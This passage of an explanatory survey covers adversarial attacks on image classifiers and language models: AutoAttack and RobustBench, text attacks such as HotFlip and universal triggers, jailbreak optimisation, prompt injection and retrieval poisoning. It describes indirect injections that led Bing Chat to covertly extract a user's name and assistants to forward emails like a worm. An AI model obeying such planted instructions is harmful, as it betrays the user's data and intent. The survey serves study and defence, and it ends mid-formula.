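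Most of the original tests used projected gradient descent (PGD), and Croce and Hein found two common faults in them. Testers fixed the step size in advance, although the result depends heavily on it. They also usually used the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network is extremely confident. The same problem had made defensive distillation look secure.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

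Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack, which uses the same settings for every network.

*APGD-CE* is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It takes 100 steps, starting with a step size of 2ε. At checkpoints, the first after 22 steps, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point it has found. The search therefore starts wide and becomes more local.

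*Targeted APGD-DLR* uses the same procedure with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. In its basic form, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{a - b}{h_1 - h_3}$$

where a is the logit of the correct label, b is the highest logit among the wrong labels, and h₁ and h₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the correct label has a logit of 10 and the next two labels have 6 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or −0.5. If a defence multiplies all its logits by 100, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero but this loss is still −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong label at a time, and tries the nine with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10, those are all the wrong labels there are.

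*Targeted FAB* looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct label and a target label as flat and moves towards it. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within ε.

*Square Attack* uses no gradients, so it can work on networks whose gradients are useless to an attacker. It changes randomly chosen square areas of the image, keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error, and stops after 5,000 queries.

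AutoAttack counts an image as fooled if at least one of the four attacks fools it. Three CIFAR-10 networks from Croce and Hein's tests illustrate why it needs all four:

| Accuracy under attack | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | *Controlling Neural Level Sets* | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 47.04% | 43.17% | 52.4% |
| APGD-CE | 44.75% | 79.67% | 39.99% |
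| Targeted APGD-DLR | 44.28% | 41.16% | 32.34% |
| Targeted FAB | 44.75% | 40.73% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 47.99% | 20.44% |
| All four together | 44.04% | 40.22% | 18.50% |

All three gradient attacks give similar results on the first network. APGD-CE almost completely fails on the second network, which is 81.30% accurate when not attacked. FAB has no effect on k-Winners-Take-All, the defence that deliberately masks gradients, and Square Attack works better against that defence than any of the gradient attacks.

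### A worked example with ten images

Suppose a classifier labels images 1 to 9 correctly and gets image 10 wrong before anyone attacks it.

| Attack | Images it can fool | Accuracy under this attack alone | Images still correct after this attack and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 1–9 |
| APGD-CE | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | 4–9 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 1, 2, 4 | 60% | 5–9 |
| Targeted FAB | 2, 4 | 70% | 5–9 |
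| Square Attack | 5 | 80% | 6–9 |

Four of the ten images survive every attack, so the robust accuracy is 40%. The strongest attack alone would have given 60%, and the average across the four attacks is 67.5%. Square Attack looks the weakest by itself, but it lowers the robust accuracy by ten points because it fools one image that the other attacks can't. AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that have survived so far, which saves time without changing the result.

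### RobustBench's rules

The public leaderboard RobustBench has used AutoAttack as its standard test since it started in October 2020. Croce and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network completely. The L∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel value, is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 labels) and 4/255 on ImageNet. The L2 limit is 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Entrants need a public paper on their method and must share the trained network so that the organisers can run the test themselves. Entries without a shared network are marked as unverified.

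The rules exclude three kinds of defence. The first is classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs. The second is classifiers that make random choices while labelling an image, since the same image may get different labels on different runs and robust accuracy has to be redefined. The third is classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for every image, because calculating gradients through that process is very difficult or takes a lot of computing power. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences usually make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust, and that no standard attack tests them reliably.

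These exclusions make the scores more comparable but leave out some sound methods. Randomized smoothing, for example, breaks the rule against randomness, although a mathematical proof supports it. The rules do not exclude all provably robust defenses, and RobustBench lists one such network on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

A defence can also satisfy the rules and still score too high. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on the k-Winners-Take-All network from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. An attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this type of defence had lowered accuracy even further. In response, Croce and colleagues added an automatic warning to AutoAttack for cases where Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks, since an attacker without gradients shouldn't do better than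 one with them. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks and shows the lowest known robust accuracy next to AutoAttack's figure.

### What a score certifies

A RobustBench score of 70% on CIFAR-10 for L∞ means that a network labelled 70% of the test images correctly both before and after a fixed set of attacks, none of which changed any pixel value by more than 8/255. For the other 30%, either the network was wrong from the start or an attack found a permitted perturbation that fools it. Anyone can confirm these failures by checking the images, so the score is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, whereas a certified defence gives a lower bound.

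The score also doesn't directly measure robustness to a larger ε, a different norm, rotation or a printed patch, or robustness on another set of images. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result doesn't guarantee safety in real use, because the attackers they model may not represent all realistic ones.

### The leading scores

In November 2020, the best network on RobustBench for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 65.87% and labelled 91.10% of the unaltered images correctly. It was trained on extra images, and the best network trained without them had a robust accuracy of 57.14%. The highest robust accuracy for L2 attacks was 80.53%. An ordinary network had an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.00% under either L∞ or L2 attacks.

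| Date | Leading L∞ score on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | 65.87% |
| October 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| July 2024 | 73.71% |

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2024 result. Progress was slow, at less than eight percentage points in almost four years. All of these networks used variants of adversarial training, and the gains came largely from bigger networks and more training images, many of them synthetic.

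RobustBench started without an ImageNet leaderboard. Croce and Hein's 2020 tests included one ImageNet network trained to resist L∞ perturbations. They tested it on only 1,000 images, and its robust accuracy was 27.6% at a bound of 4/255, compared with 63.4% on unaltered images. These results can't be compared directly with CIFAR-10 scores because both the images and the bound are different. By October 2021, the L∞ leaderboard for ImageNet had six entries, while the one for CIFAR-10 had 63.

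### How far more computing power can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why such a simple problem was still unsolved after a decade. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, the formula would be

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

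where L is the loss on a mixture of unaltered and attacked images, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but E remains however much anyone spends. In the full version, E and B also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

The formula showed that the previous leading networks were too large and had been trained on too few images. With the same amount of computation as one of them, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size and raised the score from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their record network was larger and trained on 500 million samples.

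The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Even with perfect synthetic images, matching human performance would take an estimated 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. These predictions extend far beyond the experiments, which used around 10²² operations in total. They also assume the same general type of network and training, so a better method could change them.

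### Altered images that also mislead people

To check whether the 90% limit was an error in the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the altered versions. The three people then labelled the originals and were about 25 percentage points more accurate. Assuming people would recognise all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set of altered images would be 90.46%.

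The team called an altered image valid if two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had added something that looked like another kind of object.

A change of 8/255 is sometimes enough to alter what a person sees in images this small, although the norm bound was meant to prevent that. All 727 invalid images are within the bound, so a classifier could score 100% only by keeping the original label where people no longer recognise the object. Excluding these images raises the record network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

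The study was small, and the three people who labelled the images also wrote the paper. The images were designed to fool a network, and images designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further. It is also unclear how much of the close match between the two estimates of 90% is coincidence. But a few clear examples are enough to support the central finding, which fits earlier work by Guy Gaziv and others. They found that images designed against robust networks mislead people more easily than images designed against ordinary ones. As networks improve, invalid images may therefore account for a growing share of their remaining errors.

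### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A

Two other well-known tests from 2019 involve no attacker. One of them, ImageNet-C, consists of ImageNet photographs that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich altered with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for corruptions like these and reports the average accuracy over all types and levels. A classifier that recognises a photograph at four of the five levels of fog gets 80% of the credit for the foggy versions of that photograph, whereas a test that counted only the worst case would give it none.

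ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that Hendrycks and others selected because a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified them. The objects may be small, partly hidden or in an unusual setting, so the benchmark measures how well a classifier recognizes objects in difficult scenes. Hendrycks and others called the photographs "natural adversarial examples", but they are not adversarial examples in either sense used here, because nobody designed them to cause an error.

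Croce and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, networks trained to resist small perturbations, particularly in the L2 norm, tended to handle common corruptions much better than ordinary networks. But average performance under random fog and noise doesn't measure how a network performs when someone searches for a change that causes an error.

### Language models that attack defences

RobustBench excludes defences that need a specially designed attack, because designing one takes an expert's time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could design such attacks. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers, in the researchers' original code. It also includes 24 defences from a Google self-study course, whose authors rewrote published methods to make them as easy to analyse as possible.

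For each defence, the agent gets the code, a norm bound and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the bound. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half its original value. Scoring is automatic, and a successful attack is the same kind of result human researchers aim for.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers divided the task into four steps. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model on real code in the first tests, the number of real defences that remained fell at every step:

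| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from pixel values to label probabilities | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable, so that it has gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Carry out a many-step attack that succeeds | 11 |

Many failures had little to do with adversarial examples. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow programming library, mostly because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent sometimes produced gradients that pointed in a useless direction, and it never identified a fix. Giving it the paper that described a successful attack on the defence didn't help much.

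The conference version, from July 2025, has higher scores. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these success rates:

| Attacker | Simplified defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models are almost equal on the simplified code, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real defences. A test that used only the exercises would not have shown most of the difference between them.

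The remaining 63% are not all failures by the agents, because a defence that really works may stay above half of its original accuracy under any attack. The network by Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.04% under AutoAttack, so it would count as unbroken by about half a percentage point. The researchers also caution that breaking their copy of a defence doesn't prove that the original is broken, since they may have used worse settings.

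In March 2026, the project's page of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The published rates are therefore for models from the first half of 2025 and probably understate what later models can do. If agents learn to design adaptive attacks reliably, benchmarks could include the defences that RobustBench now excludes.

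## Attacks on text models and the discovery of prompt injection, 2016–2023

### Why text resists the image method

Image attacks rely on being able to change pixel values by tiny amounts, which lets an attacker follow the gradient in small steps without altering the content of the picture. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and a reader can see every replacement. Replacing one word can also change the correct answer. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, for example, a classifier may be right to switch from positive to negative.

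Without a norm bound, researchers used rules of thumb to preserve the meaning. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) lists several, such as flipping a character, changing a word's number or gender, and substituting a synonym. Synonyms easily fooled even large pre-trained language models, according to the literature review *Pre-Trained Models* (2021), which adds that machine-made examples are often of poor quality. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates the problem with two automatic methods, TextFooler and BAE, applied to a review that promises "some fine acting". TextFooler broke the grammar by replacing "rewarded" with "recompense", and BAE reversed the meaning by replacing "fine" with "bad". A tester who keeps the original label would count BAE's change as a successful attack,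 although the classifier may have read the new sentence correctly.

### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of a passage without changing the original text. They attacked systems built for SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. These systems are usually scored by F1, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how much the words in the system's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

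Their main method, AddSent, turns the question into a statement about something else. Suppose the question asks which division of the broadcaster ABC handles domestic television distribution. A program changes "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", then picks a fake answer of the right grammatical type, here "Central Park". It combines these into a statement that NBC's Central Park division handles foreign distribution. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject sentences that contradict the true answer. The attacker then tries the remaining sentences, up to five, and keeps the one that lowers the score most.

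Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems. AddSent reduced their average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4, and none of them was robust to it. They ran further variants on the four systems they had used during development:

| Text added to the paragraph | Access to the system | Average F1 of four systems | F1 of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| AddSent: the worst of several related sentences | A few queries | 31.3 | 79.5 |
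| AddOneSent: one such sentence at random | None | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddCommon: ten common words | Many queries, with probabilities | 46.1 | not tested |
| AddAny: ten words, some from the question | Many queries, with probabilities | 6.7 | not tested |

People also did worse under AddSent, but much of that drop comes from the scoring, which takes the worst of several trials and so also picks up ordinary human mistakes. AddOneSent is therefore the fairer comparison, and people lost only 3.4 points under it. AddAny is the most damaging attack, but its output is gibberish, and nothing in the search prevents that output from contradicting the answer.

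The reading systems treated a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC because the two shared so many words. Jia and Liang call this fault *overstability*. They contrast it with the *oversensitivity* of an attacked image classifier, which treats two pictures with the same content as different. Resistance to tiny perturbations would not correct overstability, since a system that ignores small differences may confuse such sentences even more often.

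### HotFlip's estimate of a swap

Attackers with access to the weights could still use gradients on text, though less directly than on images. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier that reads news reports one character at a time. The classifier represents each character as a list with one entry per symbol in its alphabet, with a 1 for the symbol present and 0 for the others. The gradient of the loss J therefore has an entry for every symbol at every position, including symbols that aren't in the text.

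Replacing symbol a with symbol b at position i lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If the loss were linear, it would change by the second gradient entry minus the first:

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{i,a}}$$

Take an alphabet of three letters and the text "ba", with these gradient entries:

| Position | Entry for a | Entry for b | Entry for c | Estimated effect of each swap |
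|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, now "b" | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | to a: +0.3; to c: +0.6 |
| 2, now "a" | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.3 | to b: +0.5; to c: −0.7 |

The best swap is "c" in the first position, which gives "ca". The largest entry is the 0.9 for "b" in the second position, but that swap requires subtracting the 0.4 for the "a" already there. If the loss was 0.3 before the swap to "ca", it should rise to about 0.9, which lowers the probability of the correct label from 74% to 41%.

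HotFlip estimates the effect of swapping one character for another with the same approximation as the fast gradient sign method. But each step here jumps from one symbol to another, so the estimate can be badly wrong and the attacker has to check it by running the classifier. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols allows 13,800 single swaps, which would take 13,800 runs to test, but one forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to estimate the effects of all of them. To combine several swaps, HotFlip uses a beam search, which extends a few of the most promising partial solutions at each step and drops the rest.

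HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters in a news report to fool a classifier, and it needed about 4% on average. In one report, changing the last letter of "mood" switched the classifier's label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. The attack succeeded on 98.16% of reports against the ordinary classifier and on 69.32% after adversarial training. The changes lowered people's median accuracy only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

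Ebrahimi and colleagues found it much harder to fool a classifier by replacing whole words. They allowed a replacement only if it had a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and they excluded function words such as "the". Under these rules they found adversarial examples for just 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. Misspellings produced far more examples because readers can usually recover the intended word, whereas the classifier may treat the misspelling as a different word.

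### Universal triggers

Eric Wallace and others dropped the requirement that the added text should make sense. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short sequence of tokens that causes the same error when attached to any input. For a target label ỹ, the trigger solves

$$\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(\tilde{y},\, f(t_{adv}; t)\right)\right]$$

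where t is an ordinary text, f(t_adv; t) the model's output when the trigger precedes it, and 𝓛 the loss for the target label. Averaging over many texts has the same purpose as averaging over many photographs did for the adversarial patch of Brown and colleagues, because the trigger has to work whatever surrounds it.

The search starts with a meaningless sequence, such as "the" repeated. The model represents each token by an embedding e. For each position, the search looks through the vocabulary for the replacement embedding e′ that minimises

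$$(e' - e)^\top \nabla_{e} \mathcal{L}$$

This calculation applies HotFlip's estimate to embeddings and averages the gradient over a batch of texts. The attacker replaces tokens and repeats it until the trigger stops improving.

Wallace and colleagues barred words that express sentiment from their triggers, but a three-word trigger still reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger reduced it to 46% and a ten-word trigger to 13%. The researchers also attacked models that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, putting a single word in front of it reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Each of the five best trigger words also reduced the accuracy of a model that had not been used to find them, from about 91% to 1% or less on those pairs.

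Accuracy on contradictory pairs fell much less, by between 8 and 19 percentage points on average. Wallace and colleagues connect this with biases in the training data. People who wrote contradictions for the dataset often added a negative word, so models learned to treat such words as a sign of contradiction. Such triggers exploit a pattern that predicts the label in the training data, much like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described the same year.

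Triggers could also steer language models that generate text. One trigger, designed for the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, caused it to produce racist text after harmless user input and also worked on a version about three times as large. The main practical weakness of triggers is their visibility. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out that the word sequences have no meaning and that people easily notice them, but this matters only if someone reads the input before the model processes it. Designing a trigger takes an expert, but anyone can then copy it.

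### Text optimisers and image perturbations in 2023

By 2023, companies were training chat models to refuse harmful requests and avoid abusive language. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make such models produce particular toxic words. They used two text optimisers, ARCA and GBDA, which could choose up to 30 tokens of the user's message but could not alter the markers that the application places around it. When its tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of attempts against GPT-2, which had no safety training. Against Vicuna, which had safety training, ARCA succeeded in 8% of attempts and GBDA in 1%.

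Carlini and colleagues devised a test to find out whether the attacks had failed because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were poor. They looked for beginnings of sentences after which GPT-2 almost always gives the same next word, as "Obama" follows "Barack". They then used brute force to find rare preceding text that makes it give a different word. Knowing that a solution existed, they tested whether the optimisers could find text that produced that word. ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Their failure against Vicuna was therefore no evidence that Vicuna was safe.

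The researchers next attacked open models that accept pictures as well as text. These models convert a picture into embeddings that the language model processes alongside the word embeddings, so the gradient reaches the pixels. Starting from random noise, projected gradient descent (PGD) found a picture that produced the chosen toxic words in every case on every model tested. Two of these models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, were built on Vicuna, a language model that the text optimisers had rarely attacked successfully.

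The text attack was limited to 30 tokens, while the image attack could change the picture by any amount, so the two experiments were not equally constrained. Even so, the image changes needed were small, and the attack proved that some embeddings make the language model misbehave. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better optimiser could find ordinary text with the same effect. Within weeks, Zou and colleagues found such text, using automatically optimised suffixes that defeated the refusal training of chat models. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes the result as simple yet potent.

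In 2023, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the same weakness for a different purpose, to attack the user. They added perturbations to pictures and sound recordings so that, when a user asked a model about one of them, the model gave an answer chosen by the attacker or followed the attacker's instructions for the rest of the conversation. By then, other researchers had shown that an attacker could do this with plain sentences, without using gradients.

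### The naming of prompt injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on Twitter. He asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to disregard the request and output a joke phrase instead. GPT-3 output the phrase. It did so even when he warned in the request that the text might contain deceptive directions and insisted that the model ignore them.

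Developers were building products by attaching whatever the user typed to a fixed instruction and sending the result to GPT-3 as a single string. The programmer Simon Willison saw a security problem in this and called it *prompt injection* in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). The start-up Preamble also claims the discovery, in a reader's comment on the newsletter Latent Space. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro studied such attacks in the same year and, according to the review *SoK* (2026), divided them by goal into *goal hijacking*, which makes the application do something else, and *prompt leaking*, which makes it reveal the developer's instruction.

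Both happened in public within days. A recruitment company's Twitter bot used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users got it to reveal its instructions and post a threat against the US president. The AI Incident Database (2022) records the episode. Product developers were slow to find a remedy. In June 2023, *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023) reported that a user could make PAREA, a service for improving the wording of questions, write computer code instead, and that 30 other applications had similar weaknesses.

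### One sequence of tokens

Willison took the name from *SQL injection*, an old attack on databases. A carelessly written program builds a database command by joining its own text to a name typed by a visitor. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the database takes the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs what follows. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats anything in the name as a command.

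A language model has no equivalent rule. It receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, so a sentence in a document can affect the output in the same way as a sentence from the developer. Chat applications insert special tokens to show where each message starts, but these are further inputs to the same calculation. Training can teach a model to give more weight to text after one marker than after another, but this is only a tendency, and unusual text may overcome it.

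Willison also discusses a later paper that attributes successful injections to "role confusion", in which a model infers the source of a text from its style as well as from the markers. When the researchers reworded injected text to read less like text from a trusted role, while keeping its meaning the same to a human reader, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Early attempts to separate instructions from data failed. Goodside suggested putting the user's text in quotation marks according to the strict rules of a data format, but Brian Mastenbrook soon found an input that got past them. Willison wanted an interface with separate fields for instructions and data, but one GPT-3 model already had them and was still vulnerable. A second model that checks for injections can also be attacked, because it reads the attacker's text too. Marco Buono showed this with an input that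 also instructed the checker to report no injection, and the checker did so.

Removing everything that looks like an instruction does not solve the problem either, because such text is often a legitimate part of the data. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) gives the example of a passage for translation into Spanish that includes a question about the name for a group of crows. The model should translate the question. If it answers the question instead, it has treated data as an instruction, and if it leaves the question out, it has resisted the injection but produced an incomplete translation. A test that counts only successful injections would not distinguish the incomplete translation from the correct one.

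Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he could reliably prevent SQL injection but not prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought enforcing separate fields for instructions and data would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing type of language model. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, still called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem", in a statement reproduced in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025).

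### Instructions from a third party

In the first examples, the application's user typed the malicious text. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that the text could come from someone who never uses the application. They called this *indirect prompt injection*. An attacker can put instructions in text that the application will read when the victim asks an ordinary question, such as a web page read by a search assistant, an email processed by a mail assistant, or the comments in a software package consulted by a programming assistant.

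The researchers' main real-world target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. It could read the page open in the user's browser, so they hid instructions in a part of the page's code that the browser does not display. In one test, the instructions were to find out the user's real name without arousing suspicion. Bing Chat answered a question about the weather, then asked about the user's plans and job. Once the user had given a name, it offered a link with the name encoded in the address. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker. The instructions had set only the goal and the need for discretion, and the model chose the topics of conversation. In other tests, Bing Chat gave false summaries of search results and promoted a fake gift-card offer.

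Greshake and colleagues also built mock applications with access to email, an address book and other tools. A message in the inbox could make the assistant forward it to the user's contacts, whose assistants might then do the same, spreading the message like a computer worm. Injected instructions also persisted in an assistant's stored notes, an early example of the attacks on agents' memory that researchers later studied in detail. Attacks on the programming assistant GitHub Copilot worked in small examples but were much less effective in larger programs.

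These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeeded. The mock applications received prepared content, and the Bing Chat tests used pages on the researchers' own computers, so they did not show how often a planted page would reach a user through a search. Defenders now had to consider that Bing Chat accepted certain forbidden prompts from a web page, even though it ended the conversation when a user typed them. They also had to consider that injected instructions usually continued to affect the model for the rest of the conversation. People have since put such instructions on real web pages, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) classifies examples by purpose, including identifying AI bots, disrupting systems and stealing data.

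Prompt injection needs far less expertise than the attacks on text classifiers. HotFlip and universal triggers require a model's weights or a good substitute, while Greshake and colleagues wrote their instructions in English for a system whose internal design they did not know. The attacker also has no original text to preserve.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

People often confuse prompt injection with *jailbreaking*, as Willison (2024) complained. Carlini and colleagues distinguish the two by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get output that the model's developer has forbidden, such as instructions for building a bomb. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, and a third party tries to take control of the model through the data it reads.

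Willison's own definition, quoted on the blog maxime.sh, depends on how the prompt is built. An attack is prompt injection if it relies on an application joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted instruction, and jailbreaking if it tries to get past the model's built-in safety filters. The definitions differ on the Twitter bot, where the attackers were users but hijacked a developer's instruction. Many researchers call that case *direct* prompt injection and reserve "indirect" for attacks by a third party.

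The attacker's identity affects both the attack and the defence. A jailbreaker can use strange-looking text, see the reply and try again. A third party may have to hide the text from the user, often can't see the conversation and must guess what the user will ask. But the third party can aim for actions that no safety filter would forbid. Forwarding an email is a normal task for a mail assistant and is harmful here only because the user never asked for it. A model that refuses every dangerous request could therefore still send the user's private messages to a stranger.

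## Attacks through retrieved documents, 2023–2026

### Web spam and retrieval by embedding

Web spammers were planting documents to mislead retrieval systems long before language models read search results. They filled pages with popular search terms, built networks of pages that linked to one another to look important, and showed search engines different text from what visitors saw. In 2000 Andrei Broder, then chief scientist of the search engine AltaVista, named the study of this manipulation *adversarial information retrieval*. A web spammer usually wants visitors, so the page also has to persuade the people who open it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the person who asked may see only the model's answer, not the planted document.

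Keyword spam targets systems that match words. Many RAG systems use a *dense retriever*, which compares embeddings instead. It has one encoder for queries, E_q, and one for passages, E_p, and often scores a passage p for a query q by the inner product of their embeddings:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q, p) = E_q(q)^\top E_p(p)$$

The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores. Some systems use cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both embeddings so that only their directions affect the score.

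Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the weakness. Suppose a query has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and an honest passage that answers it has (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.96. If an attacker writes a passage with the embedding (0.75, 0.66), its cosine similarity to the query is about 0.997, so it ranks first. The calculation ignores whether either passage is true. If the system uses the plain inner product, an attacker can also exploit the length of an embedding. A passage at (0, 3) points in a rather different direction from the query, with a cosine of only 0.6, but its inner product is 1.8, so it ranks above both of the others.

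### Passages that match many questions

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, looked for passages that a retriever would return even for questions the attacker had never seen. Given a set Q of training questions, the attacker wants the passage a with the highest average score:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q_i \in Q} E_q(q_i)^\top E_p(a')$$

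The search starts with a random passage from the collection and makes 5,000 attempts to improve it. Each time, it picks one of the passage's 50 tokens at random, uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to shortlist 100 replacements, computes their actual scores and keeps the best. A passage's average score across a group of questions equals its score against the average of their embeddings, so the search is in effect optimizing the passage for the centre of the group. To cover more topics, Zhong and colleagues grouped similar training questions into clusters and made a passage for each.

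They tested the attack on Natural Questions, a set of real questions with about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The table gives the share of new questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, trained without labelled questions | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, then tuned on labelled web searches | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
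| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack worked on at least half of the questions for all of these retrievers. The passages also worked in other collections. Fifty passages optimised against Contriever on the Wikipedia questions reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions in a financial collection.

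The planted passages rarely worked on other retrievers, however. Success was below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever, so the attacker needs the weights of the retriever in use. BM25, a standard method that matches words, never returned a planted passage. The passages were also strings of unrelated words, and the small language model GPT-2 could distinguish them from real passages almost perfectly.

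Much of the attack's success came from unusually long embeddings, as in the (0, 3) example. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length, success against Contriever fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's ordinary top-20 accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. Switching to cosine similarity reduced success to zero but also lowered accuracy to 49.8%.

A string of unrelated words can crowd out useful passages, but it contains no false claims. Zhong and colleagues therefore also tried passages that began with a fixed conspiracy claim and optimised only the rest. One such passage reached the top 20 results for 11.7% of questions. With ten passages, at least one reached the top 20 for 59.6% of questions.

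### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, attacked the answer as well as the ranking. Their attacker picks a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook. The attacker can add a few texts to the collection but can't read the collection or query the system's language model. For M target questions Qᵢ with false answers Rᵢ, the attacker looks for the set of planted texts Γ that solves

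$$\max_{\Gamma} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\left(\mathrm{LLM}\left(Q_i;\, \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\, D \cup \Gamma)\right) = R_i\right)$$

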